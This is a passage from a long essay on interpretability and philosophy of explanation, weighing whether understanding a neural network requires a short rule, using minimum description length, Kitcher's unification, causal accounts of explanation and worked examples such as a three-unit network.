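The better rule makes five mistakes, but it still gives the shorter description because listing them in a small catalogue of exceptions adds less length than changing the rule to avoid them.

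The same sum can be used to choose between the sine law and the cruder rule that the angle in water is three quarters of the angle in air. Suppose a table lists the angle in water for every whole degree in air from 1 to 89, rounded to a tenth of a degree. The three-quarters rule is off by as much as 18 degrees, so a plain list of corrections needs 8 bits per row, or 712 bits. The sine law needs no corrections, and in a language with a sine function it takes far fewer than 712 bits more to state than the three-quarters rule, so its total is smaller. If the table has only its first ten rows, neither rule needs corrections, and the three-quarters rule has the smaller total because it is shorter to state.

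Counting the rule's length also prevents overfitting, which is fitting accidents in the data. A polynomial of degree nine or less can pass through any ten points with different horizontal positions. It usually predicts an eleventh point badly, and its ten coefficients take about as many bits as the points. Grünwald presents this preference for short rules as a good strategy when data are scarce, and denies that it assumes a simple world. The method selects longer rules as more data justify them.

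The total length of a description does not by itself show how much of the data is regular. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) describes the Kolmogorov structure function, a formal way to separate structural from random information. For each possible length of a rule, the function gives the number of bits still needed to pick out the data. If the first hundred bits of a rule shorten the rest of the description by thousands of bits, and the next hundred shorten it by only a hundred, the structure is probably in the first hundred.

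### Noise in measurements

The philosopher James McAllister denies that scientific laws compress data. In *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data* (2003), he argues that raw data are incompressible because every measurement depends partly on disturbances that follow no pattern. In his view, laws describe patterns that the data show only with a certain amount of noise. One of his examples is Johann Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, which agreed with the measurements to within one part in 40,000 but did not reproduce them exactly.

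Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe replied in 2005. According to Wheeler, their main point was that dozens if not hundreds of published studies have compressed empirical data, on subjects from protein structure to wildfires. These studies use minimum message length, which Chris Wallace and his colleagues began developing in 1968 and which is closely related to minimum description length. The method records a curve and then the distance of each measurement from the curve.

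Suppose a physicist measures 1,000 falls in a vacuum to the nearest millimetre, over distances of up to 65 metres. Each distance takes 16 bits, so the list takes 16,000 bits. If the formula for falling bodies is never off by more than 2 millimetres, each error has five possible values and takes about 2.3 bits. If the formula itself takes 100 bits, the two-part description takes about 2,400 bits. The list is therefore highly compressible, even though the errors may be pure noise that nobody can shorten.

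McAllister (2005) answered these critics in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data*. Wheeler reports his objection that the method still needs an entry for every measurement, so an infinite data set would remain infinite. Wheeler replies that the universe may contain only a finite amount of data. Comparing the number of bits added per measurement gives a reply that does not depend on cosmology. Each further fall adds 16 bits to the plain list and 2.3 bits to the two-part description, however many falls there are.

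McAllister also appealed to statistical tests of randomness, but raw data fail one of the tests he discusses. About 30 percent of physical measurements begin with the digit 1, and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9. A code that uses this fact saves about 0.3 bits per first digit, compared with a code that treats all nine digits alike.

Wheeler's argument is more convincing when he limits it to laws without lists of errors. He accepts that many scientific laws are "lossy", meaning they give up some accuracy for brevity. For example, the usual formula for a pendulum ignores friction and the width of the swing. Adding the errors makes the description exact again, but most scientists are content to leave them out.

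Unlike a pendulum, a network has no friction or dirt, and the same input gives the same output numbers, apart from small differences in how computers round. So if a rule fails to predict some of a network's outputs, the cause is something in the network and not an outside disturbance.

### Programs that take too long

Irregular data can come from a very simple rule. Wheeler's example is Rule 30, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram studied. It starts with a row of cells in which only one is on. Each new row follows from the one before:

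- If a cell and its right-hand neighbour were both off, the cell copies the previous state of its left-hand neighbour.
- Otherwise, it takes the opposite of that state.

The first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111, where 1 means on and 0 means off. The pattern soon becomes so irregular that a person looking at a small part of it would struggle to find any rule. Wheeler uses this to argue that local disturbances in nature might also come from simple laws, though the example shows only that this is possible.

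A person who knows Rule 30 can work out any cell, but filling in the first thousand rows takes about a million steps. Kolmogorov complexity counts only the length of the program, not those steps. They would matter a great deal to Mach, whose aim was to save labour.

The board game Go is a more extreme case. A short program could play it perfectly by trying every possible continuation and choosing a move that leads to the best result. But Lillicrap and Kording estimate that there are about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games alone, so no computer could finish the search. They say nobody knows a compact way to judge a Go position *instantaneously*. The qualifier is necessary because the search program is also compact.

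Lillicrap and Kording contrast Go with tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, though anyone can avoid losing by following three rules. A search program for tic-tac-toe would also be short, but a person can use the three rules without doing the search. They suspect that Go has no such small set of rules. Whichever few rules a player learned, the rest would still contain a lot of useful information. A claim that a network has a short rule should therefore include how long the rule takes to use.

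### Three things to shorten

"A short description of a network" can refer to the network's parameters, its input-output behaviour, or an argument that shows why it behaves as it does.

Even the three-unit network from the beginning of this report can behave the same way with different parameters. Doubling the weights and bias that lead into h₂, and halving its outgoing weight from −2 to −1, changes four of the nine parameters but none of the outputs. A complete description of the parameters therefore has to record which version someone built, a detail that a description of the behaviour can leave out.

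A network's parameters are a very short description of its behaviour compared with a table listing its output for every input. For a network that classifies black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, the table would need 2⁷⁸⁴ rows, or about 10²³⁶. If the network has 100,000 parameters of 16 bits each, they take up only 1.6 million bits, and a computer can use them to work out any row. By this measure the parameters are already a short rule, so people who ask for a short explanation of the network evidently want either a rule much shorter than the parameters or one that a person can follow.

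An argument can be short in another way. Suppose someone wants to show what the three-unit network returns for all 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. They could run the network 10,000 times. Or they could write *s* for the sum of the two inputs and notice that, whenever *s* is at least 1, h₁ equals *s* and h₂ equals *s* − 1. The output is then

*s* − 2(*s* − 1) = 2 − *s*

When *s* is 0, the output is 0. Two lines cover every pair and show what each unit contributes. The argument about the nine parameters is now shorter, though the list of parameters is the same length. Researchers have applied the same idea to formal proofs about small trained networks.

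### The training program as an explanation

The distinction between these three targets matters most for the program that trained the network. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. The code can regenerate every parameter from the training data and the random seed, a number that fixes the computer's random choices, as long as the computer does the arithmetic in the same order. Such a description is exact and covers inputs that nobody has tried, so it seems to have everything a short rule should have.

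The description of an image classifier is not short if it includes the training data, because the photographs take up far more bits than the network trained on them. Lillicrap and Kording accept this and divide the description into compact principles and incompressible data. As an example of incompressible data, they give what adults know about balloons, such as that they are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. Nobody could derive these facts from a principle, and a network that deals with the everyday world has to store many like them. Lillicrap and Kording also report that researchers cannot readily reduce networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 free parameters, and even the reduced networks are not readable.

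The training program is a harder case when a rule generates the data. One line of code can generate all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A training program of 100 lines with 40 characters each takes about 32,000 bits. If the adding network has 100,000 parameters of 16 bits each, the program is about one-fiftieth as long as the parameters it produces, which makes it an excellent description of the network when judged by length alone.

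This program explains well why training produced the network, but someone who has only the program cannot tell whether the network adds by carrying digits, as children do at school, or by looking one digit ahead. To find out, they would have to train the network and then study it as if they had never seen the program. Changing the seed alters only a few bits of the description, yet the new network might add differently.

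Go complicates Lillicrap and Kording's division into principles and data. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned the game by playing against itself, without human games. Its code and seed are therefore a short description of its parameters, although reproducing the parameters from them would take millions of games. A Go network can be hard to understand even when it has learned nothing from the outside world except the rules. Its parameters hold the results of a very long calculation, and the short program cannot replace them because it takes so long to run.

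Lillicrap and Kording prefer the training program for a practical reason. People who understand it can change it and build networks for other tasks, whereas a finished set of parameters is of little use outside its own task. This gives people a real understanding of learning, but not of the trained network.

Lillicrap and Kording also consider the hope that networks or brains, like gases, have a compact description at a middle level. Physicists can predict much about a gas from its temperature and pressure without following each atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the comparison holds for brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be different and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

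However, they don't rule out that people will one day find an intermediate language for trained networks. They propose a demanding test, which is that people should be able to use the language to write a powerful network without training it. The Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote number by number passes a modest version of this test, though Breakout is much simpler than Go or recognising photographs.

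### A blueprint and an engine

In an online exchange about interpretability, one participant objected to treating explanation as a trade-off between brevity and accuracy. They gave the example of a Toyota Corolla, whose blueprint lists every plate and cable. Someone who wants to know how the car moves needs to understand the combustion engine, and a more compact blueprint would not help.

Another participant agreed that people were measuring the wrong length, but still thought that explanation was a kind of compression. On this view, the long version of an explanation is a step-by-step record of everything the network does on every training example, and understanding comes from shortening this record rather than the list of parameters. A seventeenth-century scholar who learned how a spark forms and how petrol burns and expands could in principle follow a frame-by-frame account of the Corolla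 and eventually be convinced that the car can move. The account would still be too long for anyone to hold in mind at once.

This is why the training program is a disappointing explanation. It shortens the source of the network but not the record of what the trained network does. The two-line argument about the three-unit network shortens the record, because one line replaces thousands of separate calculations.

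The length of an argument depends on what it is meant to establish. A short argument can show that the three-unit network never returns more than 1 for whole numbers from 0 upwards, but that claim doesn't determine what the network returns for the inputs 2 and 1. The lengths of two explanations are comparable only if the explanations establish the same thing with the same precision.

### How far rounding can shorten a trained model

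Researchers have measured how far they can compress the parameters of trained language models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects this compressibility to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory covers models in which many different parameter settings compute the same function, as in the doubled version of the three-unit network.

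The theory measures the volume of settings around a good one that are almost as good. Suppose that a model has two parameters and that its error is the sum of their squares. The settings with an error below a small tolerance ε form a disc, whose area shrinks in proportion to ε. If the error depends on only one of the parameters, the settings form a strip, whose width shrinks in proportion to the square root of ε. The exponent of ε, called the learning coefficient and written λ, is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. Apart from small corrections, picking out a setting within the tolerance takes λ × log₂(1/ε) bits. For a tolerance of 1/1,024, that is 10 bits for the disc and 5 for the strip.

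Urdshals and colleagues prove that a two-part description exists in which the length needed for the rule grows roughly as λ times the logarithm of the number of examples. The value of λ is half the number of parameters in an ordinary statistical model but can be much smaller in a network, so the number of parameters can be a large overestimate of how much a network has learned.

They then tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from different stages of training. They rounded each parameter to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number of values that kept the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, from rising by more than 0.5. Over much of training, this number rose linearly with their estimate of λ, and a straight line accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the stages they included. Later copies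 needed finer rounding, so the models became harder to compress as they learned.

A rise of 0.5 is a generous allowance. In the units researchers normally use, it means the probability a model gives to the correct next piece of text typically falls to about 61 percent of its former value. The team found similar results with other allowances. They also caution that their estimates of λ depend on the settings of the estimation method and probably differ from the true values.

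Even drastic rounding leaves a long description. The largest model in the study has 6.9 billion parameters. Rounding each to one of 16 values would take 4 bits per parameter, or about 3.5 gigabytes, and rounding each to one of two values would still take more than 800 megabytes. Rounding keeps an entry for every parameter, even when a short program could generate them all, as it can for a network trained on sums. The compressed size is therefore an upper limit on the length of the shortest description.

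It also gives the number of bits without showing what they are used for. Urdshals and colleagues hope that such measurements can distinguish a network that has memorised its examples from one that has learned a general solution, since memorising should use more of the parameters. If so, an unusually compressible network would be a good place to look for a short rule, but a researcher would still have to work out the rule from the rounded parameters.

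## Whether understanding requires a short rule

Many people who look for short rules in neural networks think that nobody can understand a network without one. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People understand a field of facts when they can command those facts with less than the facts themselves.
2. Only a short rule gives people that command.
3. A catalogue is therefore not yet understanding.

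Commanding the facts means being able to produce whichever one is needed. The first premise is close to Mach's economy of thought. It can be true even if the second is false, because many small generalisations, none of which follows from the others, may together be much shorter than the facts they cover.

### Fewer assumptions or fewer patterns

Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) set out to describe how science answers the question "why?" and not only "what?". On their model, people explain an event by deriving it from general laws and a statement of the circumstances. For example, the sine law, the refractive index of water and the angle of an incoming ray explain the ray's angle in the water. Hempel thought such a derivation brings understanding because it shows that people could have expected the event.

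*Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (Friedman, 1974) argues that expecting something is different from understanding it. A falling barometer gives people good reason to expect a storm but doesn't help them understand why the storm comes. Friedman also rejected the idea that explanations work by making things familiar. People are familiar with refrigerators without understanding them, and physicists explain the familiar reflection of light by the much less familiar behaviour of electromagnetic waves.

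Philosophers call Friedman's answer unificationism. As Salmon (1990) summarises it, people understand the world better when they have to accept fewer independent assumptions. For example, physicists once had separate laws for how the pressure of a gas depends on its volume and for how quickly the gas escapes through a small hole. Both laws follow, at least approximately, if a gas consists of molecules that obey ordinary mechanics.

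Friedman treats two assumptions as independent if someone could have enough evidence for one without having enough for the other. Joining laws with the word "and" therefore doesn't reduce the number of independent assumptions. For example, a statement that joins Kepler's laws of planetary motion to a law about gases in this way implies each law, but it still contains two independent assumptions.

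Philip Kitcher, another philosopher of science, objected that many good explanations draw on several independent laws at once. In articles from 1981 and 1989, he counted patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern is a template for a derivation, with blanks and instructions for filling them. In Newton's mechanics, for example, a person lists the forces on a body, divides their sum by its mass to get the acceleration, and calculates the path. The same template works for a cannonball and the Moon.

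Kitcher held that the best explanations use the set of argument templates that yields the most conclusions from the fewest templates, provided the templates strictly limit what can fill their blanks. The template "God wanted ___ to happen, and whatever God wants happens" yields every conclusion, but only because anything can fill its blank.

This account only partly supports the search for short rules. It gives people a reason to prefer a few patterns to many, but the Newtonian pattern doesn't supply the masses, starting positions and velocities needed to fill in its blanks.

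### Compression and real patterns

Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, applies a similar idea to anything people can understand, including proofs, paintings and other people. By his definition, one person understands something better than another to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. He measures length by the two-part description. What counts as useful depends on the context. For example, being able to list the fonts in a logic textbook does not improve someone's understanding of logic.

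Wilkenfeld describes a fellow student who memorised an entire proof so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the plan of the proof and the rules of the system, and works out the rest. Both can produce every line, but the logician stores much less. The case supports the premise that understanding means commanding facts with less stored information, although the logician's ability to repair a gap may impress us more than the saving in memory.

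Compression does not always help people understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that a zip file generally gives anyone more understanding than the original file. Wilkenfeld considers a possible counterexample in which someone notices a run of similar symbols in a proof, remembers a quick rule for that run and memorizes the rest. He replies that his account concerns descriptions people can use, and that people rarely store proofs this way. The reply is reasonable, but it means that counting bits cannot settle whether someone understands.

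The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that depends less on the person. Freeborn (2026) restates it in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. A pattern in data is real if a description of it is shorter than a full list of the data and predicts the data clearly better than chance. One of Dennett's examples is a striped image in which some dots have the wrong colour. Suppose 9 of 900 dots are wrong. A full list of the dots takes 900 bits. Describing the stripes might take 100 bits, and listing the positions of the wrong dots another 90, so the stripes are a real pattern. If a coin toss decided the colour of every dot, there would be no stripes to describe.

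Data can contain hundreds of small regularities that each pass this test, even if no single rule covers them all. Freeborn uses the test to judge what networks themselves understand. He suspects that their understanding usually consists of many pieces that each work locally, rather than a few reusable principles, and he calls such understanding "fractured". If he is right, a faithful explanation of a network will usually have to list these pieces.

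### Short rules that do not explain

Suppose that a flagpole is 10 metres tall and the Sun is 40 degrees above the horizon. The length of the shadow is

shadow = height ÷ tan(40°)

The tangent of 40 degrees is about 0.839, so a 10-metre flagpole casts a shadow 11.9 metres long when the Sun is 40 degrees above the horizon. The height of the flagpole and the position of the Sun explain the length of the shadow. Anyone who measures the shadow can also multiply 11.9 by 0.839 to get the flagpole's height, but the shadow doesn't explain that height, which the flagpole's makers chose. Philosophers have long used this case against Hempel and Oppenheim's model of explanation, because both calculations derive a fact from a law and the circumstances. The two calculations are also equally short, so a short rule can give the right answer without explaining it.

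Neural networks raise the same problem. In the three-unit network, the output is h₁ − 2h₂, so it is equally true that h₁ is the output plus 2h₂ for every input. But h₁ affects the output, not the other way around. A researcher can find this out by setting h₁ to zero, which changes the output, and by overwriting the output with a different number, which leaves h₁ unchanged.

Kitcher answered the flagpole problem by arguing that we can explain the sizes of most objects by how they were made or how they grew, and that this pattern covers both flagpoles and objects that cast no shadow. Adding a second pattern that works from shadows would increase the number of patterns without yielding any new conclusions.

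The philosopher Eric Barnes pointed out that Kitcher's answer is less convincing when a calculation covers the same cases in both directions. Astronomers can use Newton's mechanics to calculate a planet's position next year from its position now, or its position now from its position next year. The two calculations unify equally well, but only the earlier position helps explain the later one. Kitcher's account seems to need information about causes that counting patterns does not provide.

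Someone can also know a short rule and still have trouble answering some questions about its results, as in this example from a cipher. The rule is to start with 1 and repeatedly multiply by 3, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17 each time. The results are 3, 9, 10, 13, 5, 15, 11, 16, 14, 8, 7, 4, 12, 2, 6 and 1, and then they repeat. Someone who knows the rule can work out the result of any step, but to find which step gives 12, they would probably go through the list until they reached the thirteenth.

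Some ciphers use the same arithmetic with a prime number of several hundred digits instead of 17. A computer can calculate the result of any step in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way for today's computers to work back from a result to its step. Such a rule fits in a few lines and, unlike the search program for Go, is quick to run. If a network's outputs followed it, the network's owner could predict any output but still couldn't say which inputs lead to a given output, or how the output would change if the input grew a little.

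A defender of short rules can fairly reply that the owner understands where every number comes from and why the numbers look irregular. The cipher example is therefore a weaker objection than the flagpole example, but it still shows that people can know exactly how outputs arise without learning much of what they hoped to learn from an explanation.

### Understanding without a short rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a reading of Aristotle on which understanding a thing means grasping its cause or explanation. Wesley Salmon and James Woodward developed causal accounts of explanation in the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries. Salmon held that people explain an event by tracing the physical processes and interactions that led to it, while Woodward held that they explain it by showing how things would have turned out if something had been different.

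Neither account seems to require a short rule. If someone's knee hits a desk and an ink bottle falls over, a witness knows what stained the carpet, and knows that the carpet would be clean if the knee had missed. Defenders of laws reply that the explanation rests on laws of mechanics that the witness cannot state. *Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses this reply as the "hidden structure strategy". Such laws may well exist, but the witness's understanding cannot come from laws the witness has never heard of.

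Wilkenfeld has a better reply. He allows that his six-year-old daughter has some understanding of why he is late from work when he tells her that a meeting ran long, even though this explanation compresses nothing. He claims only that his spouse understands more, because she has been stuck in meetings and can work out what may have made this one run long. A person who can explain one late arrival may have no idea what causes the next, so single events are a poor test of explanations for a whole class of cases.

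Anatomy is a better test of whether understanding requires a short rule. The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the voice box, runs close behind the thyroid gland. On the left it first loops under the aorta, and on the right under the artery to the arm. In fewer than one person in a hundred, the right nerve takes a direct route instead. Surgeons removing a thyroid need to know this because damaging the nerve can leave the patient hoarse. Medical students cannot derive the routes of all the nerves and arteries from a short rule, so they learn them one by one. They can then say what cutting a particular nerve would do, which is the kind of knowledge Woodward asks for.

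Natural history has guided action in a similar way. Parts of Europe once had plenty of malaria mosquitoes but little malaria. In the 1920s and 1930s, naturalists found that the supposed single species was several, which they could tell apart by their eggs. Some mostly bit cattle and were much less dangerous to people. Health workers who knew which species lived where could target the mosquitoes that spread the disease.

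Anatomy is compatible with the view that understanding requires compression. One sentence about the route of a nerve covers billions of human bodies, so an anatomy textbook is vastly shorter than a description of every body. But anatomists command these facts through thousands of separate generalisations, which is a good reason to reject the premise that only a short rule gives people such command.

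A rule can still add something to the catalogue. The loop in the nerve can be explained by its inheritance from fish-like ancestors, in which the nerve took a direct path behind a blood vessel near the gills. As longer necks evolved, the vessel stayed near the heart and the nerve stretched around it. Surgeons can operate safely without knowing this history, but it explains why the same detour occurs in a giraffe, where it is several metres long, and biologists who know it can expect the detour in a mammal that nobody has dissected.

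Salmon thought that the causal and unifying accounts of explanation could largely be reconciled. One of his favourite examples is a helium balloon in an aeroplane cabin, which moves forward when the plane accelerates for take-off. The back wall pushes the air, so the pressure is higher at the back than at the front, and the difference pushes the balloon forward. Einstein's principle of equivalence also explains the movement, because it says that acceleration has the same effects as gravity, and a helium balloon moves against gravity. The first explanation is causal and describes what happened in the cabin, while the second is unifying and connects the balloon with many other cases but leaves out the air molecules.

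### A table of every answer

Suppose someone has a complete lookup table for a network and can search it instantly. An image classifier's table would be far too large to write out, so a smaller network makes an easier example. It receives ten inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs yes when at least six are 1. Its complete table has 1,024 rows.

Someone who has the table can predict every answer, find every input that gets a yes, and check any claim about the network's answers. They can also say how an answer would have differed if the input had been different, so in this respect the table passes Woodward's test. For example, an input with exactly five 1s gets a no, and neighbouring rows show that changing any of its 0s to a 1 changes the answer to a yes.

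The table doesn't show what would happen if someone altered the network's parts. Doubling the weights into h₂ and halving the weight out of it leaves the three-unit network's table of outputs unchanged. But if a researcher holds h₂ at 1 while the inputs are 0 and 1, the original network returns −1 and the altered one returns 0. The table also doesn't cover a network with eleven inputs.

However, the short rule "yes when at least six inputs are 1" doesn't describe the network's parts either. A complete table lists every input, so the rule also loses the advantage it has over a partial list. The rule is still brief, supports a reasonable guess about similar networks, and lets people see at a glance how the answers depend on the inputs. These benefits matter a great deal to people, but much less to an owner of the table who has perfect memory and instant search.

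An index of the inputs that get a yes would make the table quicker to use, but the owner could learn the same things by searching the table. Sorting the rows by similarity can help more. If the owner sorts them by the number of 1s, the answer is no in the first 638 rows and yes in the remaining 386. The owner can then replace the 1,024 answers with the position of one boundary.

Sorting the rows by their number of 1s helps because the network responds to that number. Sorting them by their answers would also put all the noes before all the yeses, but it requires already knowing the answers, so we learn nothing from it. Most tables of this size have no short description, so no easily described ordering makes them simple. An ordering therefore changes the verdict only when it reveals a regularity already in the table.

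The philosopher Ned Block described a related thought experiment in which a machine holds conversations by looking up stored replies. Freeborn notes that critics call language models "blockheads", after Block's machine, to deny that they understand what they write. Whether the machine understands is a different question from whether someone who has its table of replies understands the machine, but in both cases perfect answers leave room for doubt.

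### Understanding as a skill

The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks argue that science needs more than perfect predictions. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) describes their example of an oracle that predicts every observation correctly. They would not call the oracle a scientific theory, because scientists couldn't grasp how it arrives at its predictions. By their criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its typical consequences without doing exact calculations.

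The complete table and the cipher both fail this criterion. The sine law passes for people who know how sines behave, because they can tell without calculating that a ray will bend more the closer it comes to skimming the surface of the water. People who have never learned trigonometry cannot tell this from the same formula. For de Regt, understanding is a skill, and whether a theory is intelligible depends on its users' abilities and background knowledge.

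How short an explanation must be therefore depends on its users. An expert may see the consequences of a page of equations as easily as a beginner sees those of a single line. People who are used to a catalogue can also foresee consequences without calculating, as an anatomist does when asked what happens if a nerve is cut. So De Regt's criterion gives no general reason to prefer a rule to a catalogue.

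A critic might worry that this makes understanding a matter of opinion. Friedman accepted that understanding is psychological, but he wanted a notion of scientific understanding that stays constant for a large class of people. De Regt can answer that other people can test whether someone has the skill by asking them what will happen in a new case and checking whether they are right.

Chirimuuta applies the criterion to decoders, programs that estimate an intended arm movement from the activity of brain cells. For nearly three decades, researchers relied on a method that gives each cell a preferred direction. The method assumes that a cell fires fastest when the person intends to move in that direction, and that its firing varies with the cosine of the angle between the intended and preferred directions. A decoder using this method represents each cell as an arrow in its preferred direction,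 makes the arrow longer the faster the cell fires, and adds up the arrows.

Suppose that four cells prefer right, up, left and down, and that each fires at a rate of 10 + 10 × cos(angle), where the angle is between its preferred direction and the intended movement. For a movement 30 degrees above rightward, their rates are about 18.7, 15, 1.3 and 5. Arrows of these lengths in the preferred directions add up to 17.3 to the right and 10 upwards, which gives the correct angle of 30 degrees. If a fifth cell is added that also prefers right, the sum points only about 16 degrees above rightward. The method therefore also assumes that the preferred directions are evenly spread.

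Researchers now believe that both assumptions are false, though in live use the brain can compensate for the error that an uneven spread causes. Anyone who knows the method can still see how an estimate will change when one cell fires faster. Chirimuuta argues that newer decoders predict better but are harder to understand, so scientists have to trade prediction against understanding. The case shows that people can easily use a simple rule that misdescribes its subject, but the misdescription would be a serious fault for someone who wants to know how a network works.

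### Are the parameters an explanation?

Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued in 2021 that people can explain a network's output in the manner of Hempel and Oppenheim, by listing all the weights and the input and deriving the output from them. They thought the length of the list makes the explanation harder to manage but no less of an explanation.

Páez disagrees in *Axe the X in XAI*, quoting Hempel's requirement that laws be general and not "conveniently telescoped summaries" of a finite set of facts. He argues that a list of weights describes one artefact that serves one purpose. The objection is convincing for laws of nature, but Hempel's remark fits a lookup table better than it fits a network's parameters, which determine an output for inputs that nobody has listed.

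Páez also claims that nobody can verify the values in a network's hidden layers, because many different settings would predict equally well. Outsiders who see only the outputs face this problem, but researchers with the network's file can read every parameter.

He mentions that Erasmus and Brunet also applied Kitcher's account to machine learning in 2022, but he sets their application aside because he thinks it depends on their defence of Hempel. Applying the account is awkward because a person can derive all of a network's outputs with one template, by putting the input in the blank and then multiplying and adding as the parameters prescribe. If only patterns count, the full calculation unifies the network's behaviour perfectly, and nobody needs a shorter explanation.

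A follower of Kitcher could answer that a good pattern should cover more than one network. The parameters would then belong in the blanks, because they differ between networks, and filling the blanks would take thousands or billions of separate facts for each network. A pattern such as "add the digits from the right and carry" would do better if it fitted many adding networks with only a few facts about each. This repair is sensible, but it depends on how much information goes into the blanks, so it makes description length part of the standard and brings Kitcher's account close to Wilkenfeld's.

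Páez also quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that an explanation completely faithful to a model would have to equal the model, so people would no longer need the original. This claim is too strong, because the formula 2 − *s* gives exactly the same outputs as the three-unit network for all pairs of whole numbers whose sum *s* is at least 1, yet is much shorter than the list of nine parameters. Rudin's claim is more plausible for networks without such a regularity.

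### Scoring explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, look for standards to help researchers choose between competing explanations of a network. From several traditions in the philosophy of science, they gather what they call explanatory virtues, which are properties they think make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, simplicity, success with new data, and general laws from which particular cases follow.

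One of the virtues, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation *E* connects separate observations:

co-explanation = log [P(all observations given *E*) ÷ product of P(each observation given *E*)]

Suppose that, according to an explanation, a network will answer two questions either both with yes or both with no, with a probability of ½ for each case. If both answers are yes, the joint probability is ½, while the product of the separate probabilities is ½ × ½ = ¼. The ratio of ½ to ¼ is 2, which is 1 bit of co-explanation. If an explanation treats the two answers as independent, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0.

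A perfect rule and a complete table both score 0, because each gives every output a probability of 1, whether the outputs are taken separately or together. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer the rule. But the rule is simpler, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi count simplicity among the most important virtues of an explanation.

Another of their leading virtues comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks that a good explanation should be hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this with the expression

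log(accuracy) − complexity

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it increases the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity. The complexity is the length of the rule, and the negative logarithm of the accuracy is the length of what the rule leaves out. These two lengths add up to the length of a two-part description, so an explanation is hard to vary when no small change shortens that description.

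A catalogue can be hard to vary even if no entry follows from the others. Suppose an entry takes 40 bits to state and removes the need to list ten exceptions of 10 bits each. Deleting it would remove 40 bits but add 100 bits of exceptions. The catalogue is hard to vary if every entry saves more bits than it takes to state and nobody can shorten the total by editing one.

By these standards, Ayonrinde and Jaburi find a full record of a network's calculations accurate, precise and easy to test, but neither simple nor fruitful. They warn researchers against collecting features for their own sake, which they compare to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact. They think sciences that look for laws have tended to progress faster, but they offer no measurement of this. Biology is also an awkward example for them, since Darwin's theory relied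 on a great deal of cataloguing. They accept that sciences often begin with catalogues, and object only to stopping there.

### Short equations and mechanisms

In scientific machine learning, researchers train models on measurements of physical systems, and some search for short equations that fit the data. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, found that researchers in the field usually call such an equation interpretable because it is short. All sixteen works they compared treated a short formula as a mark of interpretability, and only two also addressed what mechanism it described.

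Rowan and Doostan imagine an experiment in which someone pushes on the end of a beam with a force *F* and measures how far it bends. A program might return the equation

*u* = λ₁*F* − λ₂*F*²

where *u* is the displacement and the two λs are positive numbers. If λ₁ is 2 and λ₂ is 0.1, the displacement rises to 10 at a force of 10 and then falls to 9.6 at a force of 12. An engineer recognises the first term as ordinary springiness and the second as stiffening, and knows not to trust the prediction that a harder push bends the beam less. Now let *F* be the hours a student spends revising and *u* the student's test result relative to the average. The equation is equally short, but it is no longer clear what the terms mean or where the formula stops working. The engineer's knowledge of beams made the equation informative.

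Rowan and Doostan also compare two formulas for more complicated systems. One is a short formula for how a substance spreads through a fluid, but it contains a term that corresponds to no known process. The other fills a whole line with logarithms and exponentials, yet engineers know that it gives the energy stored in a deformed material. They consider the long formula interpretable, but not the unfamiliar term. Their historical example is Kepler's laws, which were short and accurate, though Kepler did not know why they held. Newton derived them from his mechanics about seventy years later.

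Rowan and Doostan call a learned model interpretable only if people can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it supplies a measured part of a model derived this way. By this definition, the basic principles themselves are not interpretable, and neither is a discovery that reveals a new one. They accept this consequence, although it means that the most important discoveries in physics were not interpretable when people made them.

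Someone who favours short rules can reasonably reply that deriving many equations from a few principles is what Friedman and Kitcher meant by unification. Rowan and Doostan cite Kitcher with approval and describe the principles as a maximally compressed form of the equations. Their examples show that a short equation on its own may explain little, but they still want a short set of principles behind it. They also concede that a short equation is more likely than a network's millions of parameters to fit into a later theory, as Kepler's laws did.

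The lesson needs some care when applied to networks, since researchers already know the rules by which each unit works. But a short formula fitted to a network's outputs might contain a term that corresponds to nothing inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer.

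### The conjecture that people can understand networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability depends on an assumption they call explanatory optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of systems like generalising networks, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. The opposite possibility is that networks rely on "alien concepts", which people could not grasp even with good explanations and a lot of effort.

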